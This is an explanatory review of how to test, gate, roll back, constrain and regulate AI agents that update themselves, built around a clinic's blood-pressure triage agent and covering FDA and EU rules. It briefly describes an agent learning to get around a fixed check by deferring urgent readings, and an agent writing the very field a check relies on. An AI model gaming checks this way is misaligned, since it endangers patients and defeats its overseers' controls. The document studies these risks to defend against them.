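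One rejected proposal would have stopped treating official designations as a reason to flag a company. On the past cases, this removed 287 false alarms but made 864 correct answers wrong, almost all of them for companies that the screen should have flagged. If analysts had seen only 5% of those misses, they would have counted about 43 new errors against 287 fewer false alarms, and the change would have looked like a clear success despite adding more than 500 errors overall. The proposal easily passed the gate's first condition but failed the second, because 12.9% of the previously correct answers became wrong.

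When the supervisor raised the threshold, the simple check did about as well as the gate. In that case, flagging less happened to be the right fix, so an organisation that tested the check only on such changes could have concluded that it was reliable.

The clinic's nurses also learn much less about filed readings, so experts should grade a random sample of those readings before the nurses' corrections change the agent. The gate's task was easier in the simulation, because the right answer to every past case was known.

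The finding that no admitted change was harmful is weaker than it sounds. Akhtyamov points out that both halves of the past cases came from the same stream, so a change that passes on one half will almost always pass on the other. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no harmful changes among 144 admissions is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%. The results on new cases after the rule change are better evidence, because missed flags stayed at the level of the correct new rule.

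The simulation used only synthetic data and no language model. A fixed program with a 2% random error rate stood in for the agent, another program chose edits at random from a list, and the library already contained the right replacement. The results therefore show how a gate handles a limited set of edits, but a language model that writes its own edits could produce far stranger ones.

### Relabelling old cases when a rule changes

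When the rule changes, some old answers become wrong. If the clinic raises its threshold from 90 to 95, a reading of 93 that was correctly filed last year should now be urgent. A gate that still uses last year's answers will count the correct update as an error.

Akhtyamov tested this by leaving the old answers in place, and the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly right. The main simulation therefore applied the new rule to the stored facts of every past case before the gate used those cases.

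A person has to write the new rule as a program that can test whether an update complies with it. The agent may find its own way to comply, but people still decide what counts as compliance. If they write the rule incorrectly, the test will favour updates that reproduce their mistake.

An organisation that has already written the new rule as a program could run that program instead of waiting for an agent to find an equivalent. The agent is worth having only if it does something the rule doesn't cover, such as reading notes or combining evidence, and no program can relabel those cases. For example, if the clinic decided that nurses should take reports of dizziness more seriously, clinicians would have to regrade the relevant old readings by hand.

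### When a strict tolerance blocks the right repair

The gate's second condition also blocked some good changes. In the most severe version of the ownership change, it rejected the exactly correct replacement 24 times, and the screen recovered in only five of ten runs. The screen still wrongly flagged an average of 18.1% of acceptable companies.

The correct replacement failed because of random error. It changed the decision in roughly a fifth of past cases. In 2% of those, a random error had made the old version's wrong answer right and now made the new version's right answer wrong. These cases were about 0.5% of the answers the old version had got right, which was the limit. A smaller repair would have changed fewer decisions and passed.

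Doubling the tolerance to 1% let all ten runs recover. The gate admitted no harmful changes at either 0.5% or 1%, so the simulation can't show how much tolerance would be too much. Akhtyamov suggests adjusting the tolerance to the random error expected in the cases that a proposal changes.

This would matter much more for language models. Kim and colleagues' frozen agent gave different answers to 17 of 100 readings over five runs, so two runs differed on at least 7 readings on average. A gate with a 0.5% tolerance would probably reject an exact copy of the agent. The clinic should first compare the current version with itself to see how many answers change by chance, then look for losses beyond that.

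### Trying to disprove a lesson before storing it

Testing a new lesson on ordinary past cases may miss the patients for whom it is dangerous. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) address this by deliberately searching for such cases. Their system writes each lesson as a hypothesis that states when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to check it.

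The clinic's overbroad lesson was that pressures in the high eighties are fine for patients on two heart drugs. Tang and colleagues' system would apply it temporarily and test it on three groups of cases. The first group has similar patients whom the lesson should help. The second has cases chosen to break it, such as a patient on the same drugs who has nearly fainted. The third has old cases that the agent already handles correctly. If the lesson fails only with patients who have symptoms, the system can narrow it once and test it again. After any other failure, the system discards the lesson.

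By default, the system uses 8 cases of the first kind and 16 of each other kind. It stores a lesson if the average score on cases of the first kind rises by at least 3 points, the lesson fails on at most 5% of the cases chosen to break it, and average damage to old cases is at most 1 point.

In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped on the first group because they failed on 23% of the falsification cases, which were designed to break them. A gate that tested only for improvement would have stored those as well. Without the falsification cases, the share of stored lessons that proved harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and the agent's success rate on a test of web tasks fell from 39.8% to 37.4%.

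This handles overbroad lessons better than Akhtyamov's gate, which depends on the past cases happening to include the right exceptions. A lesson that fails with 17% of unusual patients still has a 5% chance of passing all of 16 such cases. Someone also has to think of the exceptions. If nobody realises that pregnancy matters, neither the lesson nor the cases designed to break it will mention pregnancy.

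Tang and colleagues worked mostly with tasks that software can check, such as whether a booking in a database is correct. When a language model judged the results instead, average completion of a set of app tasks fell from 78.8% to 74.1%. The clinic has no automatic check for most of its decisions. If the agent proposed 20 lessons a week, each lesson needed 24 newly graded cases, and three clinicians each spent 30 seconds on every case, the grading would take 12 hours of clinicians' time a week. That may be practical for a few important lessons, but not for an agent that writes one after every reading.

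Testing continues after a lesson goes into memory. The system counts how many times each stored lesson leads to a violation and stops using any lesson whose count gets too high.

### Update logs and rollback

Some bad updates will get through any of these gates, so the clinic must be able to find and reverse them. In Akhtyamov's design, before a change takes effect, the gate records the reason for it, the test results, and a digital fingerprint of the harness before and after. Each record also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so removing or reordering an entry breaks the chain. The gate records rejected proposals too, so a reviewer can see how many attempts came before an accepted change.

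The design allows changes only to the harness, so an engineer can undo any of them by restoring the earlier text. A fixed list of permitted edits would also let a maker describe future changes to a regulator.

Sengupta's design keeps a similar record, including how much of the total error budget each decision has used. But Sengupta left the statistical gate for harness edits out of the live coding tests because it took too long to run. A clinic that updates its agent every few hours might be tempted to skip the gate too.

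Reproducing an old decision requires more than a log of harness changes. Akhtyamov also recommends keeping the model version and settings fixed, saving tool outputs, and regularly rerunning a set of standard prompts to detect unannounced model changes.

Rollback also affects only future decisions. If the engineer removes a bad lesson after three weeks of use, the readings the agent wrongly filed during that time remain filed. The clinic should therefore store the version's fingerprint with every decision, so that it can list the patients the faulty version assessed and ask a nurse to recheck their readings.

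## Keeping fixed rules around or inside the agent

Testing each update makes bad changes rarer, and rollback limits the harm they do, but neither guarantees that an agent will never make a particular mistake. An organisation can recover some of that certainty by leaving part of the work to fixed rules.

Suppose the clinic turns the reasoning that led its agent to flag the woman with the reading of 86 over 54 into a rule. The clinic calls a patient the same day if her systolic pressure is below 90, unless her cardiologist has accepted pressures that low and she has not felt faint since her last reading. It files all other readings. The woman's cardiologist had accepted such pressures, but she nearly fainted, so she gets a call. The clinic can combine this rule with a language model in three ways.

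### The model reads and fixed rules decide

The model can read the woman's notes and record on a form whether her cardiologist has accepted low pressures and whether she has felt faint. Ordinary software takes the pressure from the cuff and applies the rule. A tester can check all eight combinations of the three facts and prove that every patient with a low cuff reading and faintness recorded on the form gets a call.

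The proof doesn't cover what the model enters on the form. If the model misses the phone call and enters "no" for faintness, the software applies a correct rule to a wrong fact and files the reading. The form should also allow "not recorded", so that the model doesn't have to answer "yes" or "no" when the information is missing. With three possible answers to each question, the table grows to 18 rows, which a tester can still check in full.

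*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) tested a general version of this design. A model translated each written policy into formal logic once. For each new case, another model extracted the facts without seeing the policy, and a solver program then worked out the answer from the facts and the translated rules. On airline baggage fees, the three larger models got 94% to 100% of cases right this way, compared with at most 38% when they read the policy and answered directly.

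On workplace conduct, both methods scored between 93% and 97%. The rules were simple, such as not working under the influence of drugs. Judging whether an incident broke them was hard, and the model had to do that with both methods.

### Cancer guidelines with and without fixed rules

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, applied the same idea to medical guidelines. Their main test used 1,000 lung cancer cases, each with a treatment plan written by the patient's doctor. A small language model read the record and entered facts such as tumour size, affected lymph nodes and earlier treatment into a fixed form. Software then calculated the cancer's stage and picked one of nine treatment scenarios. The model wrote a plan using only the guideline for that scenario.

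To isolate the effect of the rules, the researchers gave the model and the software the same patient facts and the correct stage. They then compared the scenario each one chose with the doctor's plan.

| How the scenario was chosen | Agreement with the doctor's plan |
|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% |
| Model with the guideline's rules for choosing | 59.5% |
| Model with the rules, reasoning step by step | 58.3% |
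| Software applying the rules | 79.9% |

Although the model was given the rules, it did 20 points worse than the software. The software applies its rules consistently, so its own disagreements with the doctors must have other causes. They could come from misread facts, badly coded rules, doctors who departed from the guideline, or errors in the keyword program that the researchers used to work out which scenario each doctor had followed.

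On another benchmark, the full system reached the right conclusion in 96.3% of cases, compared with 83.7% for the best method that left the decision to the model. But the rules came from the same decision trees as the correct answers, so this mainly shows that software follows a tree more reliably than a small model does. On a third benchmark, of multiple-choice questions, the advantage was less than half a point.

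The researchers also removed parts of the lung cancer system one at a time. Without the staging calculator, the model had to work out the stage itself, and exact staging accuracy fell 18.8 points, from 26.9% to 8.1%. But agreement between the final plan and the doctor's plan fell only 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. The scenario rules probably explain the difference. They depend on a few broad facts, such as whether the cancer has spread to distant organs, so many staging mistakes don't change the treatment. Testing the calculator alone would have greatly overstated its effect on the plans.

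Agreement fell by 3.2 points when the model chose the scenario rather than having software choose it, and by 12.7 points when the model received all nine guidelines while writing the plan. More of the benefit therefore came from narrowing what the model had to read than from having software do the narrowing.

Finally, Lu and colleagues tested the same scenario rules with poorer inputs. The full system, which had to work out the stage from the record, chose the doctor's scenario 67.0% of the time. When the software instead received a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage, the figure was 24.7%, although the rules ran perfectly in both cases.

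The models that read the records had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a leading model would probably read them better. It might also apply the written rules better, which would shrink the software's advantage.

### Letting fixed formulas do the adapting

Fixed rules can also control how a system adapts. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (Zhong, Su and Witbrock, 2026) simulated a care home with 30 residents over 200 days. Every week a small language model assessed the loneliest residents, and fixed formulas used its assessments to adjust who qualified for visits and how likely a visit was. In a comparison version, the model chose these settings itself. Average loneliness at the end was 0.607 with the formulas, 11.7% lower than the 0.687 with the model in control. Under a policy that never changed, it was 0.674.

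The formulas guaranteed that, whatever the model wrote, the chance of a visit could rise by at most 5 percentage points a week and never exceed 50%. Akhtyamov's credit simulation limited the agent's edits for a similar reason.

The result is weak evidence that formulas adapt better, though. In every run, the formulas simply increased visits until they reached the limits, while the unchanging policy kept the chance of a visit at 30%. Zhong and colleagues didn't test an unchanging policy set at those limits from the first day, which might have done just as well without a language model. They also ran each method only four times.

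### The agent decides and fixed rules block

The clinic could instead let the agent make the whole decision and put a fixed check between the agent and the patient records. The check might reject any reading below 80, and any reading from 80 to 89 without a cardiologist's recorded acceptance. The clinic can then prove that no such reading will be filed, whatever the model writes. The proof assumes that the agent has no other way to change the records and that the reading and the recorded acceptance are correct.

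A check stops only the mistakes that someone wrote it to catch. The woman's cardiologist did accept low pressures, so the check would let the agent file her reading of 86 even if the agent had missed the phone call.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves which policies a check of this kind can enforce. The check can enforce a ban if it can recognise the prohibited action from the facts available, but it can't guarantee that a required action will eventually happen. Ray gives the example of a policy that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The check can't reverse a payment once it has been made, and if it blocks the payment, it may block one that would have been confirmed. Similarly, the clinic's check can stop the agent from filing a reading but can't make a nurse call. The clinic needs something else for that, such as a timer that alerts a supervisor if nobody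 has called by mid-afternoon.

Simple checks can still prevent many mistakes. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 126 requirements for an airline assistant, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. Fixed checks could enforce 74% of the requirements, and 95% of those needed only a simple check, such as confirming that the person cancelling a ticket owns it. Without the checks, agents broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of runs, even though their instructions included the requirements.

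With the checks, no run could break an enforceable requirement, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent learns from the error message and tries a safer action. But the violation count excludes requirements that the checks couldn't enforce. The medical assistant had the largest share of those, about 40%.

If the check blocks an agent that learns from use from filing a reading of 78, the agent might learn to mark such readings for review in two weeks, which the check allows but is still far too slow. The clinic should therefore run its comparisons and update tests with the check switched on.

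### When fixed rules overrule good decisions

A fixed rule can also replace the agent's decision instead of only blocking it. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tested this on 600 questions about organisational policies. A small model made each decision, and a fixed controller could then overrule it. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 61.2% overall, but the effect varied widely by task.

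| Task | Without the controller | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting conflicts between policies | 40.7% | 100% |
| Checking compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Answering policy questions | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| Classifying risk | 70.7% | 47.3% |

The perfect score on conflicts means little, because the right answer to all 150 of those questions was "needs review". A rule that always gave that answer would also score 100% on them. On the other 450 questions, the controller lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. Across all 600 questions, it corrected 181 wrong decisions and changed 137 right ones to wrong.

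The researchers had also used mistakes on these same questions to develop the controller, which should have helped it. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that organisations should use fixed control only where they can state a policy precisely, such as an outright ban or a required piece of evidence.

### The agent drafts rules and people approve them

In another arrangement, the agent drafts changes to the rules but takes no part in individual decisions. Suppose the clinic's software calls everyone with a pressure below 90. From the nurses' corrections, the agent finds that many unnecessary calls go to patients whose cardiologists accept low pressures, and it drafts an exception for them. People review the draft, and if they approve it, ordinary software applies it.

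This lets testers do most of what they can do with a rulebook. They can look for gaps and conflicts, and list exactly which patients the new exception affects. The remaining risk is that people approve a bad rule. If nobody notices that the exception ignores faintness, the software will file the woman's reading and those of every patient like her. But the mistake will be the same each time, and once someone finds it, one edit will correct it.

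Reviewing drafts is harder when there are hundreds of rules. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a commercial system in which a model drafts rules from legislation and cites the clause behind each one. Experts write test cases that the rules must pass before use. The company guarantees that its software runs the approved rules correctly, but not that the model found all the relevant law or translated it faithfully.

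A second model can help by comparing each drafted rule with the sentence it came from. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), such a check found 109 of 120 planted errors that made a rule grant more access than its sentence did, and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the correct rules. The check could not detect rules that the first model had left out.

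A single error in translating the rules can cause wrong answers in many cases. When Nair and colleagues used their method to calculate income tax, each of the four models got 31% of cases right, although one had about 15 times as many parameters as another. This suggests that the main problem was something the models shared, such as the translated rules they all used. The researchers acknowledge that some of their translations had gaps.

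### The case for keeping fixed rules

Supporters of fixed rules argue that they keep people responsible for decisions. In *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, Porcelli (2026) recommends combining agents with explicit decision models so that decisions can be audited and business leaders control the logic. Lu and colleagues also argue that if a procedure is already written down and someone can name and check the facts it needs, running it is cheaper and more reliable than asking a model to work it out again for every patient.

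Simpson and colleagues, whose company sells such a system, also raise the issue of stability. They tested models on rules with nested exceptions, like the clinic's. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on spacecraft crews. When each of the other seven cases was rerun ten times, it failed every time. A more explicit prompt reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but created 20 wrongful approvals. By April most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model's name hadn't changed.

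The company's own software scored 100%, but it was certain to, because the researchers had encoded the rules that defined the right answers. GPT-5.4 also scored 100% on 20 especially hard insurance cases. As models improve, accuracy on written rules therefore becomes a weaker reason to keep fixed software. Stability is a reason to keep it whichever system scores higher, because a supplier can change a hosted model without notice, while the clinic's rules change only when someone edits them.

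### The blind spots come back

The main objection is that fixed rules fail in the cases that made the organisation want an agent. The clinic's form asks about faintness only because it mattered for an earlier patient. Suppose the next patient has a reading of 94, and her notes mention that she has been vomiting for two days while still taking tablets that lower her blood pressure. The model reads the notes, but the form has no place for this information, so the software files her reading. An agent making its own decision might have flagged her.

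The clinic could add a field for anything else that seems worrying and let the model use it to raise a patient's urgency but never to lower it. It could then prove that the combined system flags everyone the rules flag. The system might also catch patients like the woman who is vomiting, although nothing would guarantee that.

This guarantee can remove the agent's main advantage. In Kim and colleagues' remote-monitoring study, the agent missed more cases than the fixed rule but raised about a third as many false alarms. If the agent had only been able to add alarms to the rule's, the two together would have missed at most 2 cases but raised at least 148 false alarms.

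To get fewer false alarms, the clinic has to let the agent overrule the rule in some cases, and no proof will show that it overrules the right ones. The clinic can only limit where this happens. The check that blocks the filing of readings below 80 lets the agent use its judgment only on accepted readings in the eighties, so the clinic can concentrate its testing on that range.

### Which duties can be written as rules

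All these designs depend on separating the duties that software can check from those that need judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Software can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is material. The clinic's duty to phone every urgent patient the same day and make sure she is safe also has both parts. The phone system can show that the call took place, but not that the patient was safe afterwards.

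Organisations can make a vague duty checkable by replacing it with a cruder one. Hong and colleagues discuss an instruction not to offer compensation unless a customer explicitly asks for it. Software could enforce a version that blocks compensation until the customer replies with only the word "compensation", but many customers with a fair claim would never type that. The clinic's threshold of 90 is a similar compromise.

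Rhodes asked four language models to sort requirements into checkable ones and ones that need judgement. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but often disagreed on a set of 231 requirements from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers. GPT-4o classified 41 of them as checkable, while Llama 3.1 classified 145 as checkable. A person who sorted 53 whole FINRA rules found only 20 fully checkable, probably because a single rule often contains several conditions.

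On 73 requirements for a working credit agent, the four models mostly erred by calling a requirement checkable when it needed judgement. They did this for between 29% and 71% of the requirements that needed judgement. All four agreed that 41 of the 73 were checkable, but 7 of those were not. This mistake is hard to notice because the software reports that the agent has complied, so nobody looks further. The opposite mistake only wastes some money on unnecessary reviews.

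The models are old, and another AI model supplied many of the reference labels, so newer models may sort better. But staff at a clinic with a few dozen duties can sort them by hand before the agent goes into use, so they don't need a model for this.

They should also look at where each fact comes from. One of the credit agent's rules barred it from recording that a customer had consented unless the customer had done so. The record has a field for consent, but the agent fills it in, so a check that reads only that field can't show whether the customer consented. Rhodes therefore accepts a check only if it relies on information that the agent can't write.

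By that standard, the clinic's form fails too, because the model fills in the answer about faintness. If the model enters "no", the software can prove only that it filed the reading of a patient whom the model had recorded as not faint. The clinic could avoid relying on the model for this fact by asking patients to answer the question themselves whenever they send in a reading.

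## What regulators accept for systems that change

A strict update gate may satisfy the clinic, but a company that sells the agent as a medical product also needs a regulator's permission. A regulator could approve a frozen version, a range of changes described in advance, or the agent itself as a supervised operator, much like a newly qualified doctor. Most approvals so far are for frozen versions. The FDA has also approved some planned changes, but licensing an agent like a doctor is still mostly a proposal.

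### Approving one version at a time

The simplest approach is to test a version, approve it, and require another review before anything important changes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, makers generally need a further submission to change a device already on sale if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it alters the device's intended use. Makers record smaller changes in their own quality files.

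This works for a rulebook that someone edits twice a year, but not for an agent that updates its memory every Sunday. The FDA (2025) took from September 29 to December 23, 2025, to review and clear UpDoc, an app that helps people with diabetes manage their insulin. An agent that updates weekly would have changed 12 times in that period.

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe AI devices on the market as generally locked after authorisation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on European law, says makers tend to keep their devices fixed because of the cost and paperwork of repeated assessments.

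A locked device can become less accurate as patients change, as the frozen model did in Feng's intensive-care records. Regulators may not find out, because hospitals report individual incidents rather than a slow loss of accuracy. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events reported to the FDA between 2010 and 2023, which found the reporting system inadequate for AI devices.

Aviation regulators also treat fixed and changing systems differently. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which engineers train before use and then leave unchanged, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models trained before use. Engineers can retrain a model on the ground and have the new version assessed, but the guidance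 does not cover a system that updates itself between flights.

### Approving a range of changes

In 2022 the US Congress gave medical device makers another option, the predetermined change control plan. The plan states which changes are allowed and how the maker will test each one. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then release any change that follows the plan without asking the agency again.

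The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts. The examples below are invented entries for the clinic's agent.

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. One entry might let the maker revise the agent's instructions about heart patients once a month, to reduce unnecessary calls.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance. The entry might require 2,000 newly graded readings and allow sensitivity to fall by no more than 2 points below the original version's.
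3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. The entry might point out that fewer calls could mean more missed cases, and explain how the tests would detect this.

The third part also has to cover changes in combination. In an FDA presentation, *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, Paulsen (2024) asks makers to consider how one change affects another and what all of them do together. This helps catch small losses that add up over several updates.

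The FDA's guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. In the December 2024 version, the agency warns that departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order. A maker that wants to change the plan will usually need a new review.

The FDA also recommends keeping the list of changes short and specific, so that the maker can test each one. Support for a new brand of blood pressure cuff is specific enough to test, but "the agent will learn from nurses' corrections" is not, because nobody can tell in advance what it will learn or which patients that will affect. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan doesn't give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of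 the model.

### What the FDA would want from automatic updates

In the December 2024 text, the FDA says it will consider plans in which software installs its own changes. The maker has to state which changes are automatic, how often they happen, and whether they reach every customer or only one hospital or patient. The agency also suggests limiting how far automatic updates can go.

According to Paulsen's presentation, the FDA would probably also look at how the maker will monitor performance at different sites, how it will tell users about automatic changes, and whom it will notify if something goes wrong.

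Suppose the clinic's agent may record the lowest pressure that a patient's cardiologist accepts, but only between 80 and 89, only for that patient, and only from a signed note. The maker doesn't know which patients will have such notes, but it can describe every change the agent could make and test the limits exhaustively. The maker can't do the same for an agent that writes its own lessons in prose.

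US law also contains a partial safeguard against gradual decline. Many makers get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has a change plan, the FDA compares the new device with the version of the earlier device that it reviewed before any planned changes. However, an updated version that passes its own review can become the standard for later devices, so the reference point can still move over a series of reviews.

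### Few makers use the plans

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4%, had an authorised change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

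Public information about these plans was also incomplete. The FDA's public documents included a list of changes for 90% of the plans, a test protocol for 83%, and an impact assessment for 72%. The full plans that the FDA reviewed may well have contained the missing parts, but a hospital choosing a device can use only what is public. For more than a quarter of the plans, it couldn't find out how the maker had weighed the risks.

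Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers remain unidentified. One likely barrier is that makers must predict changes before the product goes on sale, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says is often impossible for innovative AI devices. Some makers may also not want to update their products often.

The FDA authorised Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, together with a plan for updating it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under that plan. The new version had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data had not been used in training. It also had to be non-inferior to the previous version in patient subgroups.

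An updated Fibresolve had to pass comparisons with both the original standard and the latest version. The first comparison protects against gradual decline, and the second against losing later improvements. But people retrained the model, tested it and locked it again, so the plan covered controlled replacement rather than learning in use.

### An authorised app that talks to patients

Of the authorised devices, UpDoc is the most similar to the clinic's agent. A doctor sets an insulin plan for an adult with type 2 diabetes, and the patient reports blood sugar and symptoms by voice or text. The app then gives dosing instructions. According to McGuireWoods' *A pathway for clinical AI developers opens* (2026), UpDoc's maker describes it as the first cleared medical software in which patients talk to language models.

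UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm chooses the dose, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc doesn't mention a language model. It reports usability studies and software tests but no clinical study, and compares the app with an earlier insulin product.

UpDoc also has an authorised change plan, which lets the company adjust default blood sugar targets, add new insulins and languages, accept data from other devices, and add dosing features such as corrections for meals. Every update must pass all of its software tests, and the insulin calculation must stay deterministic. Data imported from another source must match manually entered data exactly.

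These tests suit rule-based systems. A 100% pass mark makes sense for arithmetic, but the clinic's agent would probably fail it even without an update, because its answers vary. The listed changes also don't include replacing the language model. If a new model misinterpreted what a patient said about her last injection, the dosing software could apply a correct formula to a wrong fact. The clinic's fixed rules could make the same error if a model misread the notes.

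In September 2026, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none enabled by generative AI, which seems to conflict with the company's description. The department may not count UpDoc because its language model only handles the conversation. Either way, no publicly known FDA-authorised device makes treatment decisions by reasoning in free text or learns continuously from use.

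### Monitoring the version already in use

A change plan needs numerical thresholds for updating or withdrawing a version, and the FDA largely leaves the maker to set them. Afdideh and colleagues propose a system that decides separately whether a new version may go into use and whether the current one is still safe.

In their sepsis prediction tests, a new version passed while the current one failed on a batch of distorted data. When the researchers corrupted a much larger batch, both versions failed. A hospital in that position would have no safe version to use, but an ordinary update gate would report only that it had rejected the new one.

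The new version was approved in the earlier test because it passed on a fixed set of undistorted cases. The approval therefore didn't show that it could handle the distorted data any better than the version it would replace.

The researchers also tested whether their system could detect a real change of hospital. With batches of at least 500 patients, it detected every change and raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital. But it only checks for changes in 34 recorded patient measurements, so it wouldn't detect if the same symptoms began to mean something different. A clinic would need another method for free-text notes.

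### How the EU treats planned changes

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on sale. A system needs another assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

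Article 43(4) allows a system to keep learning after approval, within limits set beforehand. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed those limits must be. A provider could probably rely on the exception for an agent that records each patient's accepted pressure within fixed limits. It would have a much weaker case if the documentation said only that the agent would "improve its judgement through experience", because almost any change would fit that description.

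Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own test for significant changes, so a change that is exempt under the AI Act may still need a new assessment under device law. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that the EU has no equivalent of the FDA's plans yet. A proposed reform would add such plans to the device regulation, but only for changes that makers can anticipate.

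The AI Act also covers credit scoring. Akhtyamov points out that it classes assessing individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, which wouldn't automatically include a system that screens companies, like the one in the credit simulation. The duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned.

Providers of credit-scoring systems normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves. No outside body certifies the system before use, although authorities can examine the documents later. A bank that buys a credit-scoring agent should ask to see the evidence behind the declaration of conformity, which may reflect only the seller's own judgement.

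### US banks have less guidance for agents than for older models

For 15 years, US banks followed SR 11-7, supervisory guidance on managing the risks of models such as credit scorecards. Under it, regulators expected banks to check that a model was sound, have people other than its developers challenge it, and keep comparing its predictions with outcomes. According to Akhtyamov, SR 26-2 replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026 and does not cover generative or agentic AI.

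When a bank replaces a scorecard with an agent, the guidance covers the older, simpler scorecard but not the agent, which is harder to test. The bank must still obey lending and consumer protection law, so the agent isn't exempt from supervision. But the bank has no agreed description of the evidence its supervisor will accept.

Banks can still apply traditional model-risk management to adaptive agents voluntarily. Akhtyamov argues that it depends on a specific version with an owner, a test result and an approval. A bank could record all of these for every change to an agent's instructions or memory. It couldn't do so for an agent that rewrites itself after every case, unless someone held the changes for review.

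### Examining an agent like a doctor

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which explores a different approach. The paper isn't draft guidance and proposes no new requirements. Formal policy could take several months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

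The FDA starts from the premise that generative AI can receive more kinds of input, and give more kinds of answer, than anyone can test. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as considering an approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". Doctors also face more situations than anyone can test, so an examination covers a sample of what they need to know, and supervised practice then shows how they treat real patients.

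Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) details a possible process in which a device would first be tested outside the clinic in ten areas, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, answering consistently when the wording changes, and treating different groups of patients equally well. For agents, testers would also check whether the device detects when a tool has failed and asks a person before doing anything irreversible.

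The maker would then confirm the results with real or simulated patients. It could replay old cases, run the device silently alongside normal care, or conduct a prospective study, in which staff use the device and researchers follow the results. The FDA would expect more evidence if the device acts more independently or if its mistakes could do more harm. Advice on whether chest pain requires a trip to hospital, for example, would need much more evidence than advice about cream for a poison ivy rash. Testers would penalise a device that sends everyone to hospital as well as one that misses emergencies.

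Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the approach's tests and clinical checks amount to ordinary verification and validation under new names. She also points out that the FDA hasn't explained how manufacturers should write the requirements that would determine the pass marks. The clinic would have the same problem, because no test can determine how many missed cases it should accept in return for fewer false alarms.

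### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before an AI device goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the original tests at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watch for falling performance.

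Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical devices approved, strongly supports monitoring after launch. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures nobody predicted. This is a good argument when the system changes, because evidence about an old version soon loses its value.

But the first patients would bear the extra risk. Monitoring also has to cover the readings the agent files, not only its urgent alerts. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

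The agency also has to deal with language models that change without the device maker's involvement. Arnold & Porter's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) describes a range of options, from recording the change to getting the FDA's permission before using the new model. Innolitics suggests rerunning a standard test every night to detect unannounced changes. This would catch a large drop in performance but could easily miss a change that affects only rare cases.

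Model developers could also give the FDA confidential information about their models, and device makers could refer to that information in their applications. This would be voluntary, and it wouldn't count as approval of the model. The device maker would still have to test the finished product.

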